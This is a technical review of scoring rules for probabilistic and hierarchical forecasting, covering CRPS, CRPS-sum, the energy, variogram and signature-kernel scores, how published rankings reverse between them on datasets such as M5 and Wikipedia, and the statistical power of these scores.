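Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani (2026) used the same data in *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down*. Their method, e2eTD, forecasts only 154 of the series, all at department level or above. It reconciles these forecasts, draws sample totals and splits each total at random among the products, using splits that were likely in the past. The table gives some of their level scores next to those of de Rezende and colleagues. The last column reweights the published level scores by the number of series at each level.

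| Method | Level 1 | Level 10 | Level 12 | Equal weight per level | Weight by number of series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Rezende and colleagues | 0.081 | 0.304 | 0.264 | 0.162 | 0.269 |
| e2eTD | 0.074 | 0.323 | 0.272 | 0.164 | 0.279 |
| Long: top-down means, independent products | 0.122 | 0.386 | 0.306 | 0.215 | 0.316 |
| HINT, a neural network | 0.268 | 0.312 | 0.289 | 0.283 | 0.290 |
| Seasonal naive, reconciled | 0.241 | 0.395 | 0.410 | 0.300 | 0.402 |
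| Past sales on the same weekday | 0.509 | 0.429 | 0.310 | 0.436 | 0.332 |

The worst score is nearly seven times the best at level 1 but only 1.6 times the best at level 12. When every level has equal weight, Long beats HINT, and the reconciled seasonal naive beats the plain record of past sales. Weighting levels by their number of series reverses both results, because level 12 then has 71% of the weight. Neither average shows that the neural network is a poor choice for planning a national budget but a good one for stocking shelves.

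The pattern is different on 16 levels of data from Favorita, an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. e2eTD is best at every level, but a forecast based on past sales on the same weekday is only 2% worse for the total. Zambon and colleagues attribute this to Favorita's shorter history and strong weekly patterns. M5 has more than five years of data, so a fixed distribution of past sales misses its trends. HINT comes last on Favorita, with more than twice e2eTD's loss at the bottom level.

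Combining the levels can make a ranking less stable. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, studied the parallel contest for point forecasts, which used the same weights with a squared-error measure. They repeatedly split the products into two halves and compared the rankings of the top 50 teams on each half. The correlation between the rankings was at least 0.60 at every level, including 0.80 at level 1 and 0.93 at level 12, but only 0.56 for all levels combined. They think the top and bottom levels tend to favour different teams, so a small change in the data can change the combined ranking. When they combined only those two levels, a weight of about 0.05 on the top kept most of the stability. The total would then still count about 1,500 times as much as an average product in a store.

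*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) re-scored the published M5 forecasts of the best 50 teams and found that CRPS favoured teams with narrower forecasts, while the log score favoured teams with wider ones.

### Where a gain at the top comes from

A better score for the total can come from more accurate forecast means, a better description of how the series move together, or errors that happen to cancel in the sum.

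Better means are the easiest to detect. The mean of a total is the sum of its parts' means, so dependence between the parts cannot change the squared error of the mean forecast. If that error falls along with the CRPS, better means explain at least part of the gain. Négiar and colleagues report that CLOVER's CRPS gains mostly appear in squared error too. On road traffic, giving the network the history of the other series improved accuracy by 66%. This improvement probably came mainly from better means, since traffic at one junction helps to predict traffic at the next.

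Zambon and colleagues removed one component of e2eTD at a time and measured how much the loss rose:

| Component removed | M5, level 12 | M5, average of levels | Favorita, level 16 | Favorita, average of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence between products when splitting | +0.4% | −0.6% | +2.4% | +4.7% |
| Reconciliation of the upper forecasts | +0.6% | +8.8% | +0.3% | +7.3% |
| Holidays, promotions and other outside information | +0.7% | +18.3% | +0.1% | +0.7% |

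On M5, outside information barely improves forecasts for single products but greatly improves the average score across levels, so most of its value lies at the upper levels. The row on dependence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method splits each sampled total without changing it. Removing dependence from the splits therefore cannot affect levels 1 to 9, apart from sampling noise.

The comparison with Long is also ambiguous. Long uses the same smoothing models but draws each product independently, and its loss is 65% higher than e2eTD's at level 1 and 12% higher at level 12. Zambon and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing dependence between products. But Long also lacks reconciliation, and removing reconciliation from e2eTD raises its loss by 8.8%. In addition, Long's estimate of each product's variance does not grow with the horizon.

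A cleaner test keeps every bottom series' distribution fixed. The evaluator rearranges one model's samples for each store into the rank order of another model's samples, then adds them up again. Any change at the upper levels then comes from dependence alone. The co-moving and offsetting forecasts differ only in dependence, so it accounts for the entire 5.2-loaf gap between their chain scores of 13.2 and 18.4. Randomly shuffling one model's samples, as Li and colleagues did, is simpler and needs no second model.

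A model can score well on a total because its errors for individual stores happen to cancel. If a model is wrong about the mean of each of 100 independent stores by a tenth of a standard deviation, the CRPS of the total rises by 48% when every error is upwards, but by only about 0.5% when the directions are random. Two models that are equally good at every store can therefore differ by almost half in their CRPS for the total. If they differ only because one model's errors happened to cancel, the gap should not persist over several evaluation windows, but M5 had only one window, of 28 days.

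## Published comparisons in which the ranking changes

A model can forecast individual stores better than its rival but forecast the chain's total worse. Published tables that report more than one score show how often this happens. Most of the tables below date from 2019 to 2024. Newer models have overtaken many of the models in them, but researchers still use the same scores.

### How often the order changes

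Salinas and colleagues, who introduced CRPS-sum, compared ten methods on six datasets and printed both per-series CRPS and CRPS-sum. Two of the methods are classical statistical models, and the other eight are versions of a recurrent neural network called an LSTM. Three of these networks matter most here:

- The scaled independent LSTM reads all the series at once, after dividing each by its mean, and draws the random noise for each series independently.
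- The low-rank copula LSTM also reads all the series at once, but it links their noise through a copula with a simplified correlation matrix.
- GP-Copula, the method the paper proposes, uses the same kind of copula but runs one shared network on each series separately.

The table gives their scores on three datasets, with the standard deviation over three runs of each method.

| Dataset and score | Scaled independent LSTM | Low-rank copula LSTM | GP-Copula |
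|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, per-series CRPS | 0.379 ± 0.004 | 0.247 ± 0.001 | 0.236 ± 0.000 |
| Wikipedia, CRPS-sum | 0.133 ± 0.002 | 0.241 ± 0.033 | 0.086 ± 0.004 |
| Solar, per-series CRPS | 0.434 ± 0.012 | 0.384 ± 0.010 | 0.371 ± 0.022 |
| Solar, CRPS-sum | 0.391 ± 0.017 | 0.319 ± 0.011 | 0.337 ± 0.024 |
| Traffic, per-series CRPS | 0.168 ± 0.037 | 0.165 ± 0.004 | 0.133 ± 0.001 |
| Traffic, CRPS-sum | 0.087 ± 0.041 | 0.103 ± 0.006 | 0.078 ± 0.002 |

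On Wikipedia page views, the low-rank copula LSTM has a 35% lower per-series CRPS than the scaled independent LSTM, but its CRPS-sum is 81% higher. The gap in CRPS-sum is more than three times the larger of the two models' standard deviations, so it is unlikely to come from variation between training runs. The low-rank copula LSTM's per-series CRPS is only 5% higher than GP-Copula's, but its CRPS-sum is 2.8 times as high.

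The order also changes on solar (between the two copula models) and on traffic (between the first two columns), but these gaps are smaller than the spread between runs and could easily disappear with retraining.

In the full tables, 205 pairs of methods have both scores on the same dataset, and nine of them change order. Only two of the nine have differences clearly larger than the spread between runs on both scores. One is the Wikipedia case. The other is on exchange rates, where GARCH, a classical model of changing volatility, beats an unscaled network on per-series CRPS (0.024 against 0.029) but loses on CRPS-sum (0.020 against 0.011).

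The count makes the two scores look more alike than they are, because many of the pairs include a model that failed. Several networks in the tables have normalised scores between 0.9 and 1 on both measures, and forecasting zero for every series would score exactly 1. Among the four best networks, three of 36 pairs change order.

The 2024 paper *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors* has a higher rate, probably because it compares two versions of the same model. Its method lets a network's errors be correlated from one time step to the next. The paper adds this to two networks, a Transformer and GPVar (its name for the 2019 model), on nine datasets. On one of the nine, a set of quarterly series, the printed CRPS and CRPS-sum are identical to four decimals, so either the evaluation handled one series at a time or someone copied a table. That leaves 16 usable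 comparisons, and in five of them the method helps on one score and hurts on the other:

| Network and dataset | Change in CRPS-sum | Change in per-series CRPS | Change in energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPVar, exchange rates | +72% | −18% | −29% |
| GPVar, solar | −2% | +6% | +3% |
| GPVar, hourly series from the M4 competition | −42% | +5% | +4% |
| GPVar, road traffic | −2% | +1% | +2% |
| Transformer, Uber pickups | −19% | +12% | +13% |

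In all five cases the energy score agrees with per-series CRPS, but this is weaker support than it seems. According to *MVG-CRPS* (Zheng and Sun, 2024), the energy score detects errors in the forecast mean well but is less sensitive to errors in the correlations. The energy score therefore tends to agree with per-series CRPS whether or not the forecast of the total has improved.

### What the average gains hide

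Salinas and colleagues summarise their results by saying that GP-Copula improved CRPS by 10% and CRPS-sum by 40% on average over the second-best model. The second-best model is a different one each time. These are the average ratios of three rivals' scores to GP-Copula's, including the mean squared error (MSE) of the mean forecast for single series and for the total:

| Method | CRPS | CRPS-sum | MSE | MSE of the total |
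|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank copula LSTM | 1.1 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 10.4 |
| Scaled independent LSTM | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GP-Copula with simple scaling instead of the copula | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Each of the three methods ranks second to GP-Copula on at least one measure. For single series, the runner-up is the low-rank copula LSTM on distributions and the one with simple scaling on mean forecasts.

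The 40% means that the runner-up's CRPS-sum is 1.4 times GP-Copula's, so GP-Copula's is only 29% lower. Most of the gain comes from taxi rides and Wikipedia, where the runner-up's CRPS-sum is 2.4 and 1.5 times GP-Copula's, respectively. On the other four datasets, it is at most 1.16 times GP-Copula's. GP-Copula's score on taxi rides is 0.208 with a standard deviation of 0.183, so the largest contribution to the average is also one of the least certain. The 10% for CRPS seems too low, as the scores printed for each dataset imply about 18%.

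The supplement to the same paper incidentally shows how much these scores can change when a model is reimplemented. The team rewrote GP-Copula for GluonTS, an open-source forecasting library, with small changes to how it trains. On solar, CRPS-sum rose from 0.337 to 0.404, which would have moved the method from second place to behind the scaled independent LSTM. On Wikipedia, the new version had a 36% lower CRPS-sum (0.055 instead of 0.086) but a 3% higher per-series CRPS, so which implementation is better there depends on the score used.

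The 2024 results are open to the same doubt. The standard deviations in *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors* are small, often below 1%, but they come from repeating the evaluation on the test set ten times, so they don't show how much the score would change if the model were trained again. The same two researchers also trained GPVar in the usual way for *MVG-CRPS*, where its CRPS-sum is 0.0207 on exchange rates, compared with 0.0068 in the other paper, and 0.0742 on traffic, compared with 0.1095. Differences in set-up may account for part of this, but the exchange-rate scores differ by a factor of three, which is more than the 72% change in the table above.

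### Four causes

When two scores rank the same forecasts differently, there are four main explanations apart from chance:

| Cause | What happens | What it looks like in published scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Errors at different series offset each other in the total | Good CRPS-sum, poor per-series CRPS |
| Dependence | One model describes better how the series move together | Similar per-series CRPS, different CRPS-sum |
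| Dominance by large series | One score weights series by size and the other weights them equally | The order changes even between two scores of the same single-number forecasts |
| Point against distribution | One score uses a single number and the other the whole distribution | Good sMAPE, poor CRPS, with no adding up involved |

More than one cause can be at work in the same comparison, and most tables report too few scores to separate them.

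### Cancellation: one number for eight currencies

*Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022) contains the clearest case of cancellation, which is deliberate. It tested two dummy forecasters on the exchange-rate dataset from 2019, which has daily rates for eight currencies. The first dummy averages the last known values of the eight rates and forecasts that average for every currency, with a tiny amount of random noise. If the bread chain's stores last sold 100, 50 and 30 loaves, this dummy would forecast 60 for each store. The second dummy forecasts each currency's own last value, with the same tiny amount of noise.

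| Score | GP-Copula | One average for all currencies | Each currency's last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS-sum | 0.0070 | 0.0049 | 0.0048 |
| Per-series CRPS | 0.0092 | 0.4425 | 0.0077 |
| Energy score | 0.0043 | 0.2037 | 0.0032 |

The first dummy beats GP-Copula on CRPS-sum by 30%, although its per-series CRPS is 48 times as high. The first dummy is the second one with its forecasts spread evenly over the eight currencies. This leaves the total almost unchanged, so the two dummies have almost the same CRPS-sum.

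The second dummy beats GP-Copula on all three scores, so a flaw peculiar to CRPS-sum cannot explain its result. Per-series CRPS is strictly proper for one currency, and the energy score is strictly proper for all eight together. The more likely reason is that exchange rates behave much like a random walk, in which each day's change is almost unpredictable. The last value is then about the best available centre for the forecast at any horizon, and a neural network that moves away from it mostly adds error.

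The noise in the dummies has a standard deviation of 0.0001, and reducing it further barely changes the scores. The second dummy is therefore practically a point forecast, and its CRPS is close to its absolute error. Adding a sensible amount of uncertainty should improve the score, since for normal errors the correct spread lowers the expected CRPS by 29% compared with a point forecast. *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors* tests VAR on the same dataset. VAR is a simple linear model that predicts each currency from the previous day's values of all eight and includes a spread. It scored 0.0070 on per-series CRPS and 0.0033 on CRPS-sum, better than every neural network in that paper. In *MVG-CRPS*, only one of six neural set-ups beat VAR on CRPS-sum, scoring 0.0030 against 0.0033. Winning on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn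 complicated links between series.

The 2022 paper concludes that researchers should avoid CRPS-sum where possible and use the energy score when there are few series. The first dummy supports a milder conclusion, because reporting per-series CRPS next to CRPS-sum exposes it immediately. The paper also recommends checking CRPS first, and criticizes recent work for either omitting it or relying on CRPS-sum alone. The criticism about relying on CRPS-sum alone is not quite fair to Salinas and colleagues, who include full tables for both scores and give both average gains in the text.

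Cancellation probably also explains the M4 row in the 2024 table, where the new method lowers CRPS-sum by 42% but worsens per-series CRPS, the energy score and the error of the median forecast. That dataset mixes 414 hourly series from fields such as finance, industry and demographics. Nobody would plan around their total, so a better forecast of it is of little use when the forecasts of the individual series are worse.

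### Dependence: the same stores, a different total

If two models forecast every series equally well but have very different CRPS-sums, they probably differ in how they model the dependence between series. On Wikipedia, adding correlated errors to GPVar lowered its CRPS-sum by 57%, from 0.1745 to 0.0743, but lowered its per-series CRPS by only 0.2% and did not improve its median forecasts for single pages. The gain must come from how the pages' forecasts combine, through either better modeling of the dependence between pages or errors that cancel more often. It disappeared in two variants of the method that the 2024 paper tried. The variant that learns how quickly the correlations fade over time had a CRPS-sum of 0.4839, and the one that uses a different formula for the correlations had 0.2375. Both are worse than with no correlation over time.

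The Wikipedia reversal from 2019 may have a similar cause. The low-rank copula LSTM had a worse CRPS-sum than the scaled independent LSTM, but its mean forecast of the total had about half the squared error (5.8 × 10¹¹ against 1.2 × 10¹²). This suggests that the problem was the spread of its forecasts for the total, not that they were centred too high or too low. A copula that makes 2,000 pages rise and fall together too strongly would make the total far too uncertain, and CRPS-sum has no upper limit on the penalty for that. The explanation is tentative because a few days with extreme traffic can account for most of a squared error, and Salinas and colleagues do not report how well calibrated the forecasts of the total were.

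*Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* tested how strongly CRPS-sum reacts to wrong correlations. It drew outcomes for two series from a normal distribution with a known correlation, scored forecasts that were right about everything except the correlation, and repeated this for true correlations from −1 to 1. The energy score treated positive and negative correlations alike, but CRPS-sum reacted strongly when the true correlation was negative and hardly at all when it was positive. By the formula for normal totals, if the true correlation is −0.8 and the forecaster states +0.8, the expected CRPS-sum is 47% worse than for a perfect forecast, compared with 16% worse if the two values are swapped.

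The paper calls this asymmetry a bias and argues that CRPS-sum is hard to interpret when the true correlation is unknown. The true correlation still gets the best expected score in every case, so the asymmetry does not reward a wrong forecast. It arises because CRPS-sum adds the series up before scoring them. Reversing the sign of one series turns a correlation of 0.8 into −0.8 and turns the sum of the two series into their difference, which has a quite different spread. The energy score does not change because it depends only on the distances between points, which stay the same.

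### Dominance by large series

*Pushing the Limits of Pre-training for Time Series Forecasting* (Woo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasting models on records from three large computing clusters. The models forecast the next four hours in five-minute steps, over 12 evaluation windows. The table shows some of the methods. Three of them (DeepTime, FEDformer and the linear models) forecast only a single number for each step, so their CRPS is an absolute error.

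| Method | Azure: sMAPE | Azure: CRPS | Google: sMAPE | Google: CRPS-sum | Alibaba: sMAPE | Alibaba: CRPS-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (repeats the last value) | 0.191 | 0.506 | 0.082 | 0.292 | 0.153 | 0.033 |
| DeepAR | 0.110 | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.020 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.446 | 0.247 | – | – | – | – |
| DeepTime | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.085 | 0.183 | 0.194 | 0.030 |
| FEDformer | 0.175 | 0.189 | 0.114 | 0.191 | 0.200 | 0.034 |
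| Linear models | 0.202 | 0.163 | 0.091 | 0.188 | 0.174 | 0.024 |
| Largest pre-trained Transformer | 0.080 | 0.077 | 0.060 | 0.128 | 0.155 | 0.017 |

The Azure data isolate the effect of size. They contain one measure per virtual machine, the share of its processor in use, so the comparison involves no sum across series. FEDformer has a better sMAPE than the linear models (0.175 against 0.202) but a worse CRPS (0.189 against 0.163), and both gaps are well above the spread between runs. Both methods produce point forecasts, so neither dependence nor the shape of a distribution can contribute to the change in ranking.

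The ranking changes because the two scores weight the machines differently, as in the supermarket and kiosk example. sMAPE converts each error to a percentage before averaging, while the CRPS in this table pools all the machines' errors, so busy machines count for more. FEDformer was probably better on idle machines and the linear models on busy ones. The linear models also had an advantage on CRPS because Woo and colleagues trained them to minimise absolute error.

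Differences in series size are less likely to be the cause when the ranking changes between per-series CRPS and CRPS-sum. Evaluators usually pool all series before normalizing either score, so the largest series weigh heavily in both.

### Point against distribution

On the Google data, the naive forecast beats DeepAR, a neural network that outputs distributions, on sMAPE (0.082 to 0.103) but does much worse on CRPS-sum (0.292 to 0.135). On the Alibaba data, the naive forecast has the lowest sMAPE of the methods tested, slightly below the best pre-trained model's 0.154, but its CRPS-sum is about twice that model's. CRPS-sum differs from sMAPE both in evaluating a distribution instead of a single number and in evaluating a total instead of each series.

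Woo and colleagues compute CRPS-sum on the total of only two measures, processor use and memory use, for each task on the Google cluster or container on the Alibaba one. They do not add up use across machines, so the score does not measure how well a model predicts whether the whole cluster will be busy at the same time.

In the Azure results, the ranking reverses between sMAPE and CRPS even though the series are not summed. The naive forecast has less than half the sMAPE of AutoARIMA, a classical method that chooses a model for each series automatically (0.191 to 0.446), but twice its CRPS (0.506 to 0.247).

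The naive forecast's CRPS of 0.506 on Azure is probably so high because of its prediction intervals. The software Woo and colleagues used builds intervals from the size of past errors and assumes a normal distribution. For a naive forecast, the usual formula widens them in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so after 48 steps they are almost seven times as wide as after one. That suits a series that wanders, such as an exchange rate, but processor use often jumps and then returns to its old level, so such intervals would be much too wide. The three single-number methods have no intervals. Their sMAPE on Azure, between 0.175 and 0.208, is close to the naive forecast's, but their CRPS is between 0.163 and 0.189. Repeating the last value without intervals would probably have scored near that range. AutoETS, another automatic method, had such extreme intervals on many series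 that Woo and colleagues left out its CRPS.

The same reasoning explains most of the gap on the Google data. DeepTime has nearly the same sMAPE as the naive forecast, and its point forecast scores 0.183 on CRPS-sum. If its errors were normally distributed, adding the right spread would lower this score by 29%, to about 0.130, which is close to DeepAR's 0.135. DeepAR's advantage over the naive forecast could therefore come entirely from forecasting a sensible spread. This estimate is rough because two methods with the same sMAPE can have different absolute errors.

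In an appendix, Woo and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of dependence. They trained their Transformer with two kinds of output, one that treats processor and memory use as independent and one that forecasts them jointly. The sMAPE hardly changed. On the Google data, the joint version had a slightly worse CRPS-sum, 0.119 instead of 0.115, a difference within the noise. On the Alibaba data, its CRPS-sum was much better, 0.011 instead of 0.016.

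The Alibaba gain is too large to come from dependence alone. For normal forecasts, an independent version could score this much worse than the joint one only if the errors in processor and memory use had a correlation of about −0.9. The errors would then almost always move in opposite directions, which is implausible for two measures of how busy a container is. The joint version probably also changed how wide the forecasts for each measure were. Per-series CRPS would show whether it did, but the paper reports none for this dataset. Woo and colleagues kept the independent version for their final model because it performed reliably across the datasets.

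### Whether the order still changes in recent work

Results from 2026 show the same kinds of reversal. On the M5 sales data, the e2eTD method of Zambon and colleagues beats the method of de Rezende and colleagues on Walmart's total sales but loses to it on single products in single stores. These scores are quantile losses on a slightly different scale from CRPS, but they still compare a total with its parts. Rankings can also still change between scoring a single-number forecast and scoring a distribution. The Chronos model of Nagpal and colleagues, for example, beat seasonal naive on CRPS but not on MASE.

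The two scores can also agree. The correlated noise that Li and colleagues used in their model improved both scores on the solar data, although it improved the score for the total much more than the per-series score, as in the older tables.

Such cases have become harder to find because many evaluations now report either a per-series score or CRPS-sum, but not both. The main benchmarks for time-series foundation models, such as GIFT-Eval and *fev-bench*, score each series separately, and many of the models they rank cannot produce scenarios that could be summed across series. *MVG-CRPS* reports CRPS-sum in its main tables and the energy score in an appendix. Readers cannot infer a model's rank under one score from its rank under the other.

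Artificial data could make the causes easier to separate. *FinStressTS* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates financial series from known processes, such as sudden jumps or switches between calm and volatile periods. It scores single-number forecasts by absolute error and distributions by CRPS, as two separate tasks. The series in each panel share common drivers of adjustable strength. Because the true distribution is known, an evaluator could compute the best possible score for each series and for their total, and measure how much of a model's shortfall on the total comes from each cause.

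## Testing whether a difference in scores is real

Under a proper score, the true distribution scores best on average, but a worse forecaster can come out ahead by luck because a test set holds a limited number of outcomes. Suppose store A's daily sales follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 loaves and a standard deviation of 10. One forecaster predicts exactly this distribution, and another predicts the right standard deviation but a mean of 109. The second forecaster's CRPS is 2.25 loaves worse on average, but the gap varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4.9 loaves. The second forecaster therefore scores better on about a third of single days, in 11% of seven-day tests and in 0.6% of 30-day tests.

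The number of days needed to compare forecasts depends on both the score and the type of error. The choice of score matters most for errors in the dependence between stores, which barely affect some scores.

### Two scores for a joint forecast

The energy score is the vector version of the CRPS distance formula:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=\mathbb E\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\lVert X-X'\rVert,$$

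where X and X′ are independent draws from the joint forecast, y holds the sales of all the stores, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. When the stores sell 110, 55 and 35 loaves, the co-moving forecast has an energy score of 8.2 and the offsetting one 9.9, although their per-series CRPS values are identical.

The energy score is closely related to CRPS-sum. Take any set of weights u whose squares add up to 1, and compute the CRPS of the weighted total u·X. For a fixed vector v, the average of |u·v| over all such directions u is a constant times the length of v. Applying this to both terms of the formula gives

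$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=c_d\times\text{average over all }u\text{ of }\mathrm{CRPS}(u\cdot F,\;u\cdot y),$$

where the constant depends only on the number of series d. It is π/2 for two series and 2 for three. *Fast Large Deformation Matching with the Energy Distance Kernel* (2025) proves the same identity for the distance function behind the energy score and uses it to speed up computation. CRPS-sum uses only the direction in which every store has the same weight, and per-series CRPS uses only the d directions that pick out one store each.

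The energy score is strictly proper because it averages over all directions, but this averaging also dilutes errors that appear in only a few directions. With hundreds of series, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to any given one. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) lists two common criticisms, that the energy score reacts weakly to errors in the dependence between series and that it cannot tell a good set of samples from a very sparse one.

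The variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in 2015, looks at the differences between pairs of series:

$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb E|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2.$$

The weights cannot be negative, and p is usually 0.5 or 1. Pic and colleagues note that giving more weight to nearby locations can make the score better at telling forecasts apart, because distant pairs add mostly noise.

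The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. Adding 30 loaves to every store in every scenario leaves all the differences unchanged, so a forecast with that error gets the same score. The choice of p also affects whether the score distinguishes the two bakery forecasts. In both, store A always sells more than store B, by 50 loaves on average, so with p = 1 and equal weights both score 50. With p = 0.5, the co-moving forecast scores 0.24 and the offsetting one 0.42.

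Roordink and Hess, in *Scoring rule nets*, propose a different extension, Conditional CRPS. In its simplest form, it scores the forecast for store A, then the forecast for store B given what A actually sold. In a small experiment, it was more sensitive to wrong correlations than the energy score. It requires a model that gives these conditional distributions, which a set of samples does not provide directly.

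### Measuring how well a score detects errors

Marcotte and colleagues measured the statistical power of common scores, meaning the probability that a score exposes a flawed forecast. They draw an outcome from a known true distribution, score both the true distribution and the flawed forecast on it, and record the gap. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the gap's mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average gap over n independent windows is then roughly normal, with standard deviation σ/√n. If the test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm,

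$$\text{power}=\Phi\big(\sqrt n\,\mu/\sigma-1.645\big).$$

For the forecaster who puts store A's mean at 109, 30 days give √30 × 2.25/4.94 = 2.49, and the power is 0.80.

The study covers 19 kinds of error, with 16 to 4,096 forecast values per window and different numbers of samples. To make the errors comparable, Marcotte and colleagues set the size of each error so that the log score of the joint distribution reaches a power of 0.8 with 30 windows. For a wrong mean in one series, that size is 0.91 standard deviations, as in the bakery example.

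The table gives the power of four scores for some of the 19 errors. Each figure is the highest power over all sample counts, averaged over the numbers of values. The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's means and covariances and is equivalent to the log score when all the distributions are normal.

| Error | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wrong in every series | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
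| Mean wrong in one series | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Skewness wrong in every series | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Shared positive correlation missed | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Correlations of alternating sign missed | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Correlation within pairs missed | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Two clusters of outcomes forecast as one | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

CRPS detects wrong means almost as well as the log score does, but it cannot detect wrong correlations between series. If a forecast gives each series the right distribution, its expected CRPS is the same as the correct forecast's, even if the correlations are wrong. The test's true power is therefore equal to its false-alarm rate of 0.05, however many windows are used. The table's figure of 0.08 is probably higher only because it is the largest estimate across the sample counts tried.

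The energy score can detect wrong correlations, but it needs many windows. By the power formula, raising its power from 25% to 80% would take about 200 windows instead of 30. When a forecast has fewer samples than values to predict, the power of CRPS and the energy score to detect a wrong mean falls below 20%, and both would need about 300 windows to match the log score.

Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, found that the energy score detects wrong correlations well. Their finding is consistent with the result above, since the two studies differ mainly in how much data they used. Ziel and Berk simulated two series with 512 windows and 16,384 samples per forecast. When the true correlation was 0 and the forecast said 0.4, the average gap in the energy score was about four times its standard error. With 30 windows, the same gap would be about one standard error,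 for a power of about 0.25.

Ziel and Berk also warn against judging a score by its percentage change. If the true correlation is −0.8 and the forecast correlation is 0.3, the energy score worsens by only 5% and the variogram score by 25%. But a small change can be easy to detect if it is steady from window to window.

### Errors that cost a solar operator money

Marcotte and colleagues repeated the exercise for the solar operator who chooses which plants to run and how much electricity to promise. They fitted a neural network to real solar data, treated its forecast as the truth, and distorted it in three ways. The test used 30 windows of 9,864 values each and 100 samples.

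| Damage to the forecast | Lost profit | CRPS | Energy | Variogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Every value multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 added to every value | 5.1% | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

An evaluator using only CRPS would miss the lost correlations, and one using only the energy or variogram score would probably miss the added constant, which costs the most. CRPS may detect the constant so easily because solar output at night is always zero, so even a small positive forecast stands out.

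The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. The paper's appendix gives a power of only 0.30 to 0.37 for the multiplication. The test also draws the truth and the forecast from the same set of samples, which biases the power upwards. On two other datasets, air quality and electricity use, the energy score's power to detect lost correlations was about 0.35, and the variogram score's was 0.30 and 0.71.

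Published comparisons usually have much less data than this. Marcotte and colleagues list the common set-ups:

| Dataset | Values per window | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 240 | 5 |
| Solar | 3,288 | 7 |
| Electricity | 8,880 | 7 |
| Road traffic | 23,112 | 7 |
| Taxi rides | 29,136 | 57 |
| Wikipedia | 60,000 | 5 |

Many gaps between models on these datasets are only a few per cent, and five or seven windows are rarely enough to confirm a gap of that size.

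### What follows for CRPS-sum

Marcotte and colleagues did not test CRPS-sum, but for their normally distributed test cases its power can be calculated from the distribution of the total. The table uses their error sizes and formula for a single time step, with 30 windows and enough samples to know the distribution of each forecast total exactly.

| Error | Power with 16 series | Power with 512 series |
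|---|---|---|
| Mean wrong in every series, same direction | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean wrong in one series | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Shared positive correlation missed | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Correlations of alternating sign missed | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Correlation within pairs missed | 0.12 | 0.06 |

CRPS-sum should be far better than the energy score at detecting when a forecast misses a shared correlation, because even tiny correlations add up in the total. It barely detects the other two kinds of correlation, which hardly change the total.

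The calculation does not cover skewed data, forecasts with few samples or the mixture of errors that a trained model makes. On the solar data, CRPS-sum would probably detect the lost correlations, since Li and colleagues' shuffling test clearly worsened the score for the total of their solar plants. Its power there would still depend on how much the gap in scores varies between windows, which nobody has published.

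### A score for whole paths

The signature-kernel score compares whole paths over time. The signature of a path is a long list of numbers that describe its shape, including the order in which the series move. Suppose sales at stores A and B each rise by 10 loaves, with A's rising first in one path and B's rising first in the other. Both paths start and end at the same levels, but one entry in the signature, which multiplies each change in A by the later changes in B, is 100 for the first path and 0 for the second.

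The signature kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two paths are by taking the inner product of their signatures. The score of a forecast is E k(X, X′) − 2 E k(X, y). Replacing k with minus the distance between two numbers would give twice the CRPS. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025) introduced the score for weather forecasts. Redhead and colleagues extended it in 2026 by collapsing paths of little interest into one average path, which focuses the score on extreme or costly cases.

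They tested it by damaging a known true forecast in three ways. The table gives each damaged forecast's score relative to the true forecast's. For the two signature scores, it also gives the spread over five random seeds.

| Score | Links over time removed | Links between series removed | Sudden jumps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.07 |
| Energy | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.93 |
| Variogram | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
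| Signature kernel | 1.06 ± 0.06 | 1.08 ± 0.05 | 1.88 ± 0.13 |
| Signature kernel, focused on extremes | 1.21 ± 0.19 | 1.26 ± 0.19 | 5.36 ± 1.89 |

The signature scores move in the right direction in every column, but the penalties for lost links are about as large as the spread between seeds. The true forecast's score varied by 0.05 for the plain version and 0.23 for the focused version. The comparison also puts the energy score at a disadvantage because Redhead and colleagues average it over time steps. An energy score computed on the whole path would respond to links over time.

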